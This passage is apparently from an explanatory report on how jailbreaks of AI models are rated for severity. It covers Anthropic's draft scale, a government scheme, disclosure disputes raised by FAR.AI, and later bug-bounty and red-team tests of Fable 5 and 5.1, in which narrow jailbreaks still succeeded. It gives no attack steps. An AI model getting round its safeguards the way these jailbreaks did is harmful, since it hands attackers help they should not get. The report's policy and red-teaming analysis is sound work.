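Both systems require assessors to decide which tools count as already available, which is especially difficult when those tools are other AI models with weak safeguards. If attackers can easily jailbreak one company's model, getting the same ability from another company's model adds less harm. That may be a fair estimate of the added harm, but it means that one company's careless release can lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks of other companies' models. Each developer could then truthfully say that its own failure had made little difference.

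Assessors also have to decide whether to score only the answers in a report or everything the technique might produce. Anthropic considered the reported answers when it compared Amazon's results with those of weaker models, while the government seems to have been concerned with what else the technique might produce. Testing a technique more widely would help, but someone has to choose the further tests and decide when to stop.

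The discoverability score is unclear for a simple trick that few people know. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Amazon's technique could have qualified for both scores on 11 June, the day before events brought it worldwide attention.

Neither framework names an independent judge for such cases. Researchers who report jailbreaks already have trouble with this, according to Adam Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests many leading models before release. Even his organisation finds that developers dispute the severity of its findings, set their own deadlines for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would make those disagreements easier to describe, but a developer could also use it to defend a low score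 in official-sounding terms. Outside researchers would still need a way to challenge the score.

Techzine was similarly uneasy about Anthropic proposing rules for the whole industry just after a dispute over its own model. Anthropic does benefit from a scale that gives no weight to jailbreaks like Amazon's. But it is hard to reject the underlying principle that a jailbreak matters less if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. The Forum's other members, who compete with Anthropic, have adopted that principle too.

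The scales also leave out part of the danger. Kumari reports that Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, as well as its technique. The same jailbreak can do more damage if the model can access a company's customer records than if it can only write text. Both scales cover only cybersecurity, so they don't rate a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon.

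Finally, neither Anthropic nor the government set a severity level at which a company should withdraw a model, which was the decision they had fought over in June. Anthropic did promise to begin immediate repairs after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that criminals are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It also planned to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

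### Later tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. On 30 June it wrote that nobody had yet found a universal one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable's safeguards also held when FAR.AI tested published techniques against them a month later.

Franco's tests of Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, showed that narrower jailbreaks still worked. He looked for successes on individual requests, so his results don't conflict with the absence of a known universal jailbreak. Most jailbreaks on psychological manipulation, Fable 5.1's weakest subject, would get no rating under the CJS scale or the Forum's framework because they are unrelated to cyberattacks.
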